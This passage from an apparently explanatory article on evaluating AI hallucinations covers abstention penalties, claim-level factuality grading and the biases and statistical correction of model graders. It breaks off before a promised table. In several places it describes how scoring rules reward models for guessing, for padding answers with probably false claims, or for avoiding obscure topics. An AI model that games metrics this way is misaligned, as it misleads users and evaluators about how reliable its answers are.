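Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. In the closed-rubric condition, the models saw only the question. In the open-rubric condition, they also saw the credit for abstaining, set to match penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining makes no sense at a penalty of 0, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead. *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5, so the exact version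 is uncertain.

| Model | Check | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
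| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under a closed rubric with no penalty, which is plain accuracy, the check lowers every model's score. GPT-5 drops from 0.49 to 0.42. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, the check raises all four models' scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

GPT-5's error rates can also be calculated from the first two columns of scores. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of the questions without the check (0.49 − 0.05) and on 14% with it (0.42 − 0.28). Per 100 questions, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. This lowers accuracy, which counts only right answers, but raises the score at any penalty above 7/30, or about 0.23.

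Most of the improvement occurs even when the model isn't told about the penalty. At penalty 1, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 under the closed rubric. Under the open rubric, GPT-5 scores 0.18 without the check and 0.30 with it. The penalty alone reverses the conclusion about whether the check is worthwhile, so a developer who scored SimpleQA with a hidden penalty would have had the same reason to adopt it.

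Stating the scoring rule also separates a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Most of o4-mini's lead on the ordinary test had come from guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise gained nine points of accuracy just from being told to guess.

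The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. They were too confident for the thresholds they were given. A separate confidence score with its own threshold could instead determine when a model answers, which is the idea behind selective generation.

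### Users who state no penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how much a wrong answer would harm them. Kalai and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that closed rubrics are more like ordinary use. Unlike an open test, a closed one could also measure whether a model treats an invented weight limit for a lift as more serious than an invented acronym. But each question would need a suitable penalty, and Kalai and colleagues note that different harms are hard to assess.

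Their defence is that an unstated penalty makes the test ambiguous. A model that guesses at 60% confidence is behaving well if errors cost 1 point and badly if they cost 3, but the question alone doesn't specify the penalty. Students don't have this problem because they know when they are sitting an exam and how it is marked. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always in exam mode because they are usually scored on accuracy. Stating the rules would allow a model to guess on tests that reward guessing without learning to guess everywhere.

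This is a good argument for adding open rubrics, but a weaker one for dropping closed ones. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 1.5% when told to guess. Users see how the model behaves without scoring instructions, which an open rubric doesn't measure. A model could follow every stated threshold perfectly and still guess when unsure if the user doesn't state one.

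AA-Omniscience falls between the two. Its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much. This isn't enough information to determine whether a model that is 40% sure should answer. It should decline under the net score but answer under the half penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, which sets the threshold at one third.

Not every test needs a penalty for wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) announced AA-Omniscience, it distinguished factual questions, where a model should never make things up, from tasks such as writing new software features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful.

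### Uptake

Error penalties have begun to appear in reported results. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that counts correct answers as 1 and incorrect ones as −1. Artificial Analysis's "Decision Index" includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' recommendation that developers adapt the main tests instead of adding specialised ones that few people look at.

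The most visible change is in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. In version 5, from October 2026, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the total. Artificial Analysis gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to non-hallucination, which is one minus the hallucination rate. These weights seem to favour knowledge over caution by two to one, but the incentive they create is stranger than that. In the notation above, the contribution to the index is $10A + 5(1 - H)$. Answering a small extra share $\varepsilon$ of questions, each with a probability $q$ of being right, changes the two parts by

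$$\Delta A = q\,\varepsilon, \qquad \Delta H \approx \frac{1 - q + qH}{1 - A}\,\varepsilon$$

so the extra answers raise the total only if

$$q > \frac{1}{3 - 2A - H}$$

The threshold depends on the model's own results. It is about 50% for Gemini 4 Argon and about 84% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the same answer, given with the same confidence, could raise one model's score and lower the other's. For Model C in the invented example, the formula gives 4. Since no probability can exceed 1, even an answer certain to be correct would lower Model C's score. A fixed penalty per error, like the one in the net score, sets the same threshold for every model.

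## Checking long answers claim by claim

A short factual question has one answer to grade, but a biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. With a single grade for the whole answer, an essay with one wrong date would be marked "incorrect", the same as one that is entirely made up. Evaluators therefore break a long answer into atomic claims, short statements that a grader can check one at a time.

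### Six claims about a botanist

Min and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a grader that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore, also from 2024, added a filter to remove statements that no evidence could settle. Later graders have changed the individual steps more than their order.

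Suppose a user asks about Marta Falcão, an invented botanist, and a model answers: "Marta Falcão was a Portuguese botanist. She was born in Porto in 1871. She discovered a moss in the Azores and later taught in Lisbon. Her lectures were inspiring." The grading then goes like this:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims. The second sentence becomes two claims, because the city could be right and the year wrong.
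2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She was born in Porto" becomes "Marta Falcão was born in Porto", since nobody can search for "she".
3. It drops claims that evidence can't settle, such as the opinion about the lectures.
4. For each remaining claim, the software retrieves evidence. Here it finds one entry in a biographical dictionary, about a Portuguese botanist who was born in Porto in 1874 and discovered a moss in the Azores.
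5. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
6. The software combines the verdicts into a score.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Falcão was a Portuguese botanist | the entry agrees | supported |
| Falcão was born in Porto | the entry agrees | supported |
| Falcão was born in 1871 | the entry gives 1874 | unsupported |
| Falcão discovered a moss in the Azores | the entry agrees | supported |
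| Falcão taught in Lisbon | none found | unsupported |
| Falcão's lectures were inspiring | not needed | dropped |

Three of the five remaining claims have support, so the score is 60%. It would be 67% if the grader split the first claim into "Falcão was Portuguese" and "Falcão was a botanist", and 50% if the grader kept the opinion and marked it unsupported. Scores from different graders are therefore hard to compare, even when both are called "factual precision".

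### Precision and F1@K

With $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, precision is $S/(S+N)$. FActScore averages this precision over only the prompts a model answers. A model can therefore raise its score by declining to write about obscure people, or by writing just two safe sentences about each person.

The designers of LongFact and SAFE wanted to reward completeness as well, so they added recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include, so recall is measured against a chosen number of facts, $K$:

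$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is zero if no claim has support. Compare a short answer that is entirely accurate with a long one that is wrong in a quarter of its claims:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 0 | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| Long | 60 | 20 | 75% | 86% | 83% |

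The short answer has higher precision and a slightly higher F1@10, but it scores far lower at $K = 64$, one of the values used in the original LongFact experiments. That ranking might suit someone who wants a full briefing, but it makes no sense for someone who asked a simple question. VeriScore partly corrects this by setting $K$ separately for each kind of prompt, based on how many claims models typically make in response.

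F1@K also encourages guessing. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S+N+K}$$

which is the F-score from SimpleQA with $K$ in place of the number of questions. The threshold for a worthwhile guess is therefore again half the current score, or about 11% for the short answer at $K = 64$. A model tuned to maximise this score would learn to pad a flawless paragraph with statements that are probably false.

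The choice of $K$ can also distort research on hallucination detectors. Agnimo and colleagues test whether confidence scores can predict hallucinations. For long answers, they use $K = 32$ and count any answer that scores below 0.5 as an error. A flawless answer with ten claims scores 0.48 and counts as an error, while an answer with 32 supported claims and 64 unsupported ones scores exactly 0.5 and does not. The researchers check how much their results depend on the cutoff, but no cutoff would separate short answers from false ones.

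The FActScore and LongFact prompts, from 2023 and 2024, have also become too easy for models that can search the web. In a chart by OpenAI, five models from 2025, including GPT-5-thinking and o3, have hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on these prompts with browsing enabled, and the best of them differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

### Checking against a supplied document

Often a user supplies the evidence, for example by pasting in a contract and asking for a summary. The grader then checks the answer against that document alone, so the result measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

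RAGTruth, the 2024 dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of model responses, contains nearly 18,000 responses from three tasks: summarizing, answering questions from passages, and turning structured data into prose. The models are now several generations old, so RAGTruth is more useful for testing detectors than for comparing current models. Researchers don't always use all the detail in the marks. Agnimo and colleagues give a response a quality score of 0 if it contains any marked part and 1 otherwise, so a summary with one unsupported adjective gets the same score as one that is mostly made up.

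FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) ranks models on how well a supplied document supports their long answers. It launched with 1,719 examples, each pairing a document with a request that needs a long answer. Judge models first check whether the response addresses the request, so that a model can't score well with an evasive answer, and then whether the document supports everything in the response. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with 83.6%.

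A second version with better judge models appeared in December 2025. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on it, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. These models were newer than the 2024 leader, so the lower scores probably reflect the change of judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally faithful to the documents they were given, but their scores differed widely on the same suite's closed-book questions, which test factual recall without a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on those and GPT-5 scored 55.8%.

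The pass rate for whole responses is also much lower than the pass rate for individual claims. If every response made 20 claims and each had an independent 98% chance of being grounded, only $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of responses would pass. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the claims were unfaithful.

Vectara, a company that builds search systems for AI, has ranked models by how faithfully they use supplied text since 2023. It originally graded them with a detection model called HHEM. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers introduce a replacement, FaithJudge, in which a language model consults examples of hallucinations that people have annotated. They report that this substantially improves automatic grading.

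### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test of long answers, requires models to cite sources for their factual claims, then checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. The grader searches the open web, as in SAFE, and judges each claim against a particular document, as in FACTS Grounding.

The test has 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had talked the night before about going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. One coding question is a request for five libraries in the programming language Scala that implement a particular way of keeping computers in sync. After each of the first two answers, another language model generates a natural follow-up question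 from the conversation, so every conversation has three turns.

For the first three subjects, the grader samples five cited claims from each response. A planning model then runs up to five rounds of searches and can open about two web pages and one PDF in each round. The software keeps the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words, and a judge model gives separate verdicts on reference grounding and content grounding. Reference grounding fails if the cited work doesn't exist or any detail of the citation is wrong. Content grounding fails if the work supports only part of the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is a fail.

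The *HalluHard* project page illustrates the difference with a claim that correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim passes the reference check but fails the content check. SAFE reads only the short extracts on a search results page, which may be enough to confirm that a paper exists but often not to check a detail deep inside it.

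To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of content verdicts, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The sample is small, so the gap in content verdicts is only about seven claims. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so people also sometimes differ on whether a paper supports a claim.

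Fan and colleagues tested models released up to December 2025 on all 200 coding questions and 100 questions from each of the other subjects. The figures below are hallucination rates in percent, averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
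| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | no | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | no | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

Web search halves Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but Opus does slightly worse with search on coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking does slightly worse with search on legal cases. The project page lists a rate of about 30% for both models with search, although the paper reports an average of 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

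These averages mix two units. The first three columns count claims, while the coding column counts whole responses that contain at least one faulty installation step, import or function call. If each response made five independent claims, and each claim had a 30% chance of being wrong, 17% of responses would be free of errors. A coding rate of 29% is therefore a much better result than a legal rate of 33%.

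Search fixes most citation errors but leaves many of the cited claims unsupported. On research questions, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and that GPT cited research papers more often while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from citing sources it could read.

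The rates are also a poor count of falsehoods. A true statement fails if its citation has the wrong year or if the cited paper supports only half of it, and the extraction instructions for legal answers exclude any statement without a citation, so uncited falsehoods aren't counted. The 30% is best read as the share of cited claims that a reader could not confirm by following the citation. That is a problem for a lawyer, but the figure isn't comparable with the 0.6% to 5.7% on the older tests, where a claim needed only some supporting evidence on the web.

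Sampling five claims per response keeps long answers from dominating the results. Fan and colleagues argue that it also offsets the usual advantage of brief, uninformative answers. That seems overstated. A random sample of claims has the same expected precision as the whole response, so a model that makes only a few safe claims would still score well.

#### Later turns, reasoning and obscure subjects

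Hallucinations became more common in later turns on the three subjects that require citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes, since 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. For Opus 4.5 the share was only about 4%, so repeated references are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In the legal conversations, the model that wrote these questions was told to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. In coding, where conversations narrowed from building a program to fixing one function, the hallucination rate fell with each turn.

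On legal cases, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but made little difference for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, even as the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

The models also did worse on less common material. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its responses about Python, but in 62.0% of those about Elixir and 63.3% of those about Scala. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about obscure real artworks and papers as well as invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The proposed explanation is that the training data contains just enough about an obscure paper to make a guess worthwhile.

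### Ways a good score can mislead

Some claims are so vague that they almost always pass. "Falcão worked in science" is true of any botanist, and a filter for unverifiable statements keeps it because a grader can verify it. Repetition also inflates the score. If the answer about Falcão added that she studied plants, knew about plants, lived in Portugal, had a career in botany and visited the Azores, its precision would rise from 3/5 to 8/10, although the birth year would still be wrong. Core, a method from 2024, addresses both problems by selecting distinct, informative claims before calculating the score.

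Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. "The jury rejected the allegation that he forged the will" might yield the claim "He forged the will", which turns a true sentence into a false claim. Splitting can also hide an error. If a model falsely writes that Falcão was the first woman to teach botany in Lisbon, a poor split might produce "Falcão was a woman" and "Falcão taught botany in Lisbon", which leave out the word "first". Fan and colleagues found a related problem with code. A function may be defined earlier in the same response, so a web search for that function alone finds nothing and the grader wrongly marks it as invented. HalluHard therefore judges coding responses whole.

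An answer can be misleading as a whole even when it is split perfectly into claims and each claim is true. Suppose there were two botanists called Marta Falcão, one born in Porto and the other famous for work on orchids. A biography that merged them could get a perfect score because some page supports each statement. Chiang and Lee found in 2024 that models do produce such composites and that FActScore rates them too highly. Their version of the score first groups the claims by the person they describe. Grouping wouldn't catch the error in the basketball report discussed earlier, in which a true statement that a player "added" 15 points implied that he was on the wrong team. It also wouldn't catch a summary that mentions two successful drug trials and omits eight failed ones, because the score checks only the claims that the summary makes.

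Scarce evidence matters most under distribution shift. The search found no source saying that Falcão taught in Lisbon, but she may well have taught there, and the only record may be in a newspaper that nobody has scanned. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all score such a claim the same as one that the evidence contradicts. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true for famous and obscure people alike, and the grader never accepts a false claim. If the grader can find evidence for 95% of the true claims about famous people but only 50% of those about obscure people, measured precision is 76% for famous people and 40% for obscure ones. The model would appear far less accurate on unfamiliar subjects even though its accuracy was the same.

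Reporting "contradicted" and "no evidence found" separately would make such a gap easier to interpret. HalluHard also counts a reference as a failure if the judge can't identify it, but this is more justified because the model supplied the citation and was responsible for making it traceable. If the judge finds the source but can't open it because of a technical fault or a blocked page, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination. This avoids penalising a model for a broken link, but it lets some unsupported claims through.

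## Errors made in grading free-form answers

A grader can make mistakes even when it is given the correct answer. The table below shows eight responses to the question "In what month and year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?", for which the reference answer is "July 1969". Two simple rules and a model would grade these responses very differently.

Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004 for judging summaries, counts shared words. The ROUGE-L version finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the response $c$ and the reference $r$, then

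$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{c + r}$$

Researchers who test hallucination detectors commonly use 0.3 as the pass mark. The last column follows the rules of the grading prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the corrected version of SimpleQA.

| Response | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "July 1969" | right | 1.00, right | correct |
| Paraphrased: "The seventh month of 1969" | wrong | 0.29, wrong | correct |
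| More specific: "20 July 1969" | wrong | 0.80, right | correct |
| Less specific: "1969" | wrong | 0.67, right | incorrect or not attempted |
| Partly right: "June 1969" | wrong | 0.50, right | incorrect |
| Hedged: "I think it was July 1969, but I am not completely certain" | wrong | 0.29, wrong | correct |
| Several answers: "July 1969 or July 1971" | wrong | 0.57, right | not attempted |
| Declined: "I do not know" | wrong | 0.00, wrong | not attempted |

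Exact match rejects three good answers but accepts no bad ones. ROUGE-L makes both kinds of mistake, accepting the wrong answer "June 1969" and rejecting the good hedged answer, which would pass with 0.31 if the model left out "completely". Neither rule distinguishes abstentions from errors, so neither can grade a test that scores them differently.

The model grader's rules don't make clear how to grade "1969", which is incomplete but doesn't contradict the reference. The prompt grades two other answers of this kind differently. It marks a bare "Malia" as incorrect for a question about the names of Barack Obama's two daughters, but marks "more than 50k" as not attempted when the reference is 120,000 citations.

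*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the choice of grader affects results. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered real Google queries with an accuracy of 7.8% when graded by ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and 39.0% when graded by GPT-4o-mini. Adding five sample questions with short answers to the prompt raised the ROUGE figure to 20.9% but lowered the GPT-4o-mini figure to 35.8%. The examples had mostly taught Mistral to be brief. Under ROUGE-L, a response that contains a one-word reference fails if it is longer than five words, so "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" fails when the reference is "1813". BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning, agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels even less than ROUGE did. Grading by word overlap also makes some confidence scores, including perplexity, look better than they are.

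### How closely model graders agree with people

Model graders do well when answers are short and references are clear. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers from five datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked half of them correct and half incorrect. The researchers report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

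$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two people. With chance agreement at about 50%, a kappa of 0.95 means they agreed on roughly 97.5% of the answers. The two people agreed least on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages. Their kappa was 0.85 on that dataset, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous reference answers.

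Graders agree less often as answers get harder to judge. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' long-term memory, the model grader matched the human label on 92.67% of 300 answers. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) grades solutions to detective cases from 0 to 3. Human graders gave the same grade 88.6% of the time, and four of the five automated set-ups tested matched human grades 85.2% to 86.8% of the time.

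Agreement between human and model graders was lowest in *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), where a person and a model sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, the two chose the same label for 50.0% of answers when the prompt left out the question and 54.2% when it included the question. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they chose the same label for 68.7%. Merging "correct" and "incomplete" raised agreement to between 82% and 85% in all three set-ups, so most of the difference between the set-ups came from deciding how complete an answer must be.

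A grader that gives the same answer the same mark every time can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

### Biases of model graders

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists several biases that earlier researchers found in model graders, which tend to favour longer answers, tidy formatting, wording without expressions of doubt, and text written by themselves or by related models. Length and style probably matter less when a grader compares a short answer with a reference than when it chooses between two essays. The bias against expressions of doubt is a bigger problem for hallucination tests, because a grader that marks down "I think" penalises behaviour that many of these tests are meant to encourage.

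*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research indicating that graders may prefer their own output partly because they prefer familiar text, which is roughly text with low perplexity. A grader with this bias would again be mistaking predictable answers for true ones. Self-preference doesn't seem to affect every task, since in the 400-answer audit Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well on its own answers as on GPT-4o's.

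*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that graders are also better at confirming right answers than at catching wrong ones. It proposes having the grader answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. This helps the grader catch errors when its own answer is correct but makes its grading worse when it isn't, so the method is least useful on obscure facts.

Graders don't always follow the reference answer they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and asking 13 models to grade two responses, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. A grader that follows the supplied reference should accept only the second. The table shows grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

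| Grader | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Graders usually erred by rejecting responses that matched the wrong reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement reference agreed with the grader's prior knowledge, and it was small for facts that change quickly. Larger models were not reliably better. Prompt wording mattered a great deal for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell by 48.7 points with the standard prompt, 34.1 with a firmer instruction to follow the reference, and 66.2 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

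When a grader rejects an absurd reference answer, the score depends on the grader's own knowledge as well as the test's answers. A grader that overrides mistakes in the reference can also override correct answers that it has never learned.

Graders can also rely too heavily on the information they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested graders that check whether a document is still current. They detected fewer outdated documents when an official record did not mention the replacement, even though they were given both versions. The paper also cites a finding that graders' scores shift towards earlier scores they are shown, even when they are told to ignore them. How much a grader relies on the information it is given seems to depend on the task and on how the information is presented, so good results on one test are weak evidence of good results on another.

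### Wrong, outdated and ambiguous references

A perfect grader would still give bad marks if the reference were wrong. Haas and colleagues, at Google, looked for such references in SimpleQA and cut the set to 1,000 questions. They tracked the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro along the way:

| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source and drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
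| Drop questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which gave an advantage to any model that knew that subject. In later steps, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, about 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed, and corrected others. The share of such faulty questions in the original SimpleQA may have been lower, because at several steps Haas and colleagues chose to keep questions that leading models had answered incorrectly over other questions. This also favours questions with wrong reference answers, since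 every well-informed model appears to fail them.

Adding acceptable ranges to numeric reference answers raised the score by 1.9 points, with no change to the questions or responses. The old prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so the grader rejected a response that gave Edinburgh Castle 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 when the reference was 2,111,578. The new reference accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. Small counts must still match exactly.

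Haas and colleagues looked for unclear grading rules by having the old grader mark each response ten times at a high temperature, then reading the responses whose marks varied most. Many of these added correct details, gave an approximate number, said that the information didn't exist, or hedged. The new prompt tells the grader to judge only the part that answers the question and to treat a list of candidates as not attempted unless the response settles on one.

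The final F-score of 55.6 is almost the same as the original 55.1, but only because the corrections made the test easier and the selection of difficult questions made it harder again. The average across 13 models also barely changed, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 4.4 points to 18.7 and o4-mini rose by 2.9 to 23.4, which reversed their order. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, but it was one of the three models that Haas and colleagues used to identify difficult questions, so the selection itself caused some of that loss. It may also have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, because another of the three was its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

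Reference answers can also become outdated. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this by asking only about facts that don't change or by including a date in the question, such as who was US president in 1995. This keeps the grades valid but means the test can't measure whether a model knows about recent changes.

### How grader error distorts a low error rate

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are wrong. The grader flags 90% of the wrong answers (its true-positive rate) and 5% of the right ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 47.5 of the 950 right ones, on average. The reported error rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the real one, and more than half of the flagged answers are right. This grader judges 94.75% of the answers correctly, which is better than the grader in AMA-Bench.

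Grading error also hides progress. If a new version of the model makes half as many errors, the reported error rate falls only from 9.25% to about 7.1%, and a model that made no errors would still have a reported rate of 5%. Adding more questions doesn't remove this bias. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, argues that a test of its size should give fairly stable results from run to run, but stable results can still be biased.

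The distortion can be reversed if both of the grader's rates are known. Write $e$ for the real error rate, $t$ for the true-positive rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. The observed rate $o$ is the flagged share of the wrong answers plus the flagged share of the right ones:

$$o = t\,e + f\,(1 - e) = f + (t - f)\,e$$

Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

For the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 0.05. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test distorts estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, writing it in terms of accuracy instead of error rates.

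In practice $t$ and $f$ have to be estimated from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With $n$ test answers, and with $m_w$ wrong and $m_r$ right answers in the labelled set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + e^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_w} + (1-e)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_r}\right]$$

With 1,000 test answers and a labelled set of 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the 95% confidence interval in the example is 5% plus or minus about 5.2 percentage points, which includes zero. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling more right answers helps most. With 1,000 labelled right answers, the margin shrinks to about 2.6 points.

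If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the model and ignored the grader, the margin would be about 3 points, compared with 5.2 points from 200 labels and a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for correction to beat direct human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A model grader is least useful when errors are rare, because the correction is most efficient for accuracies near 50%.

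### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for the test answers as for the labelled ones, but it allows the share of wrong answers to differ. In simulations, Lee, Zeng and colleagues held test accuracy at 50% and varied accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Their correction remained unbiased, but three alternatives that also use labelled data did not. The correction therefore still works when a distribution shift makes the model wrong more often, provided that the grader is as reliable as before.

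That condition is hard to meet when the subject changes. Suppose people measured the grader's false-positive rate as 5% on general questions, and the model is wrong 5% of the time in every subject. In biology, the grader marks 9% of right answers as wrong, perhaps because it doesn't recognise synonyms for species names. The observed error rate is about 13%, which the formula corrects to 9.5%. In history, the grader marks only 2% of right answers as wrong, and the corrected rate is 1.6%. The model's error rate would seem six times as high in biology as in history, although it is the same in both.

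The formula divides by $t - f$, known as Youden's J, so such a mismatch matters more when J is small. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J on two subjects from the MMLU-Pro test, with Gemma 4 31B as the grader. In maths, J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In biology, it was 0.18 and 0.53 respectively. The table shows how this affected the comparison between the two models.

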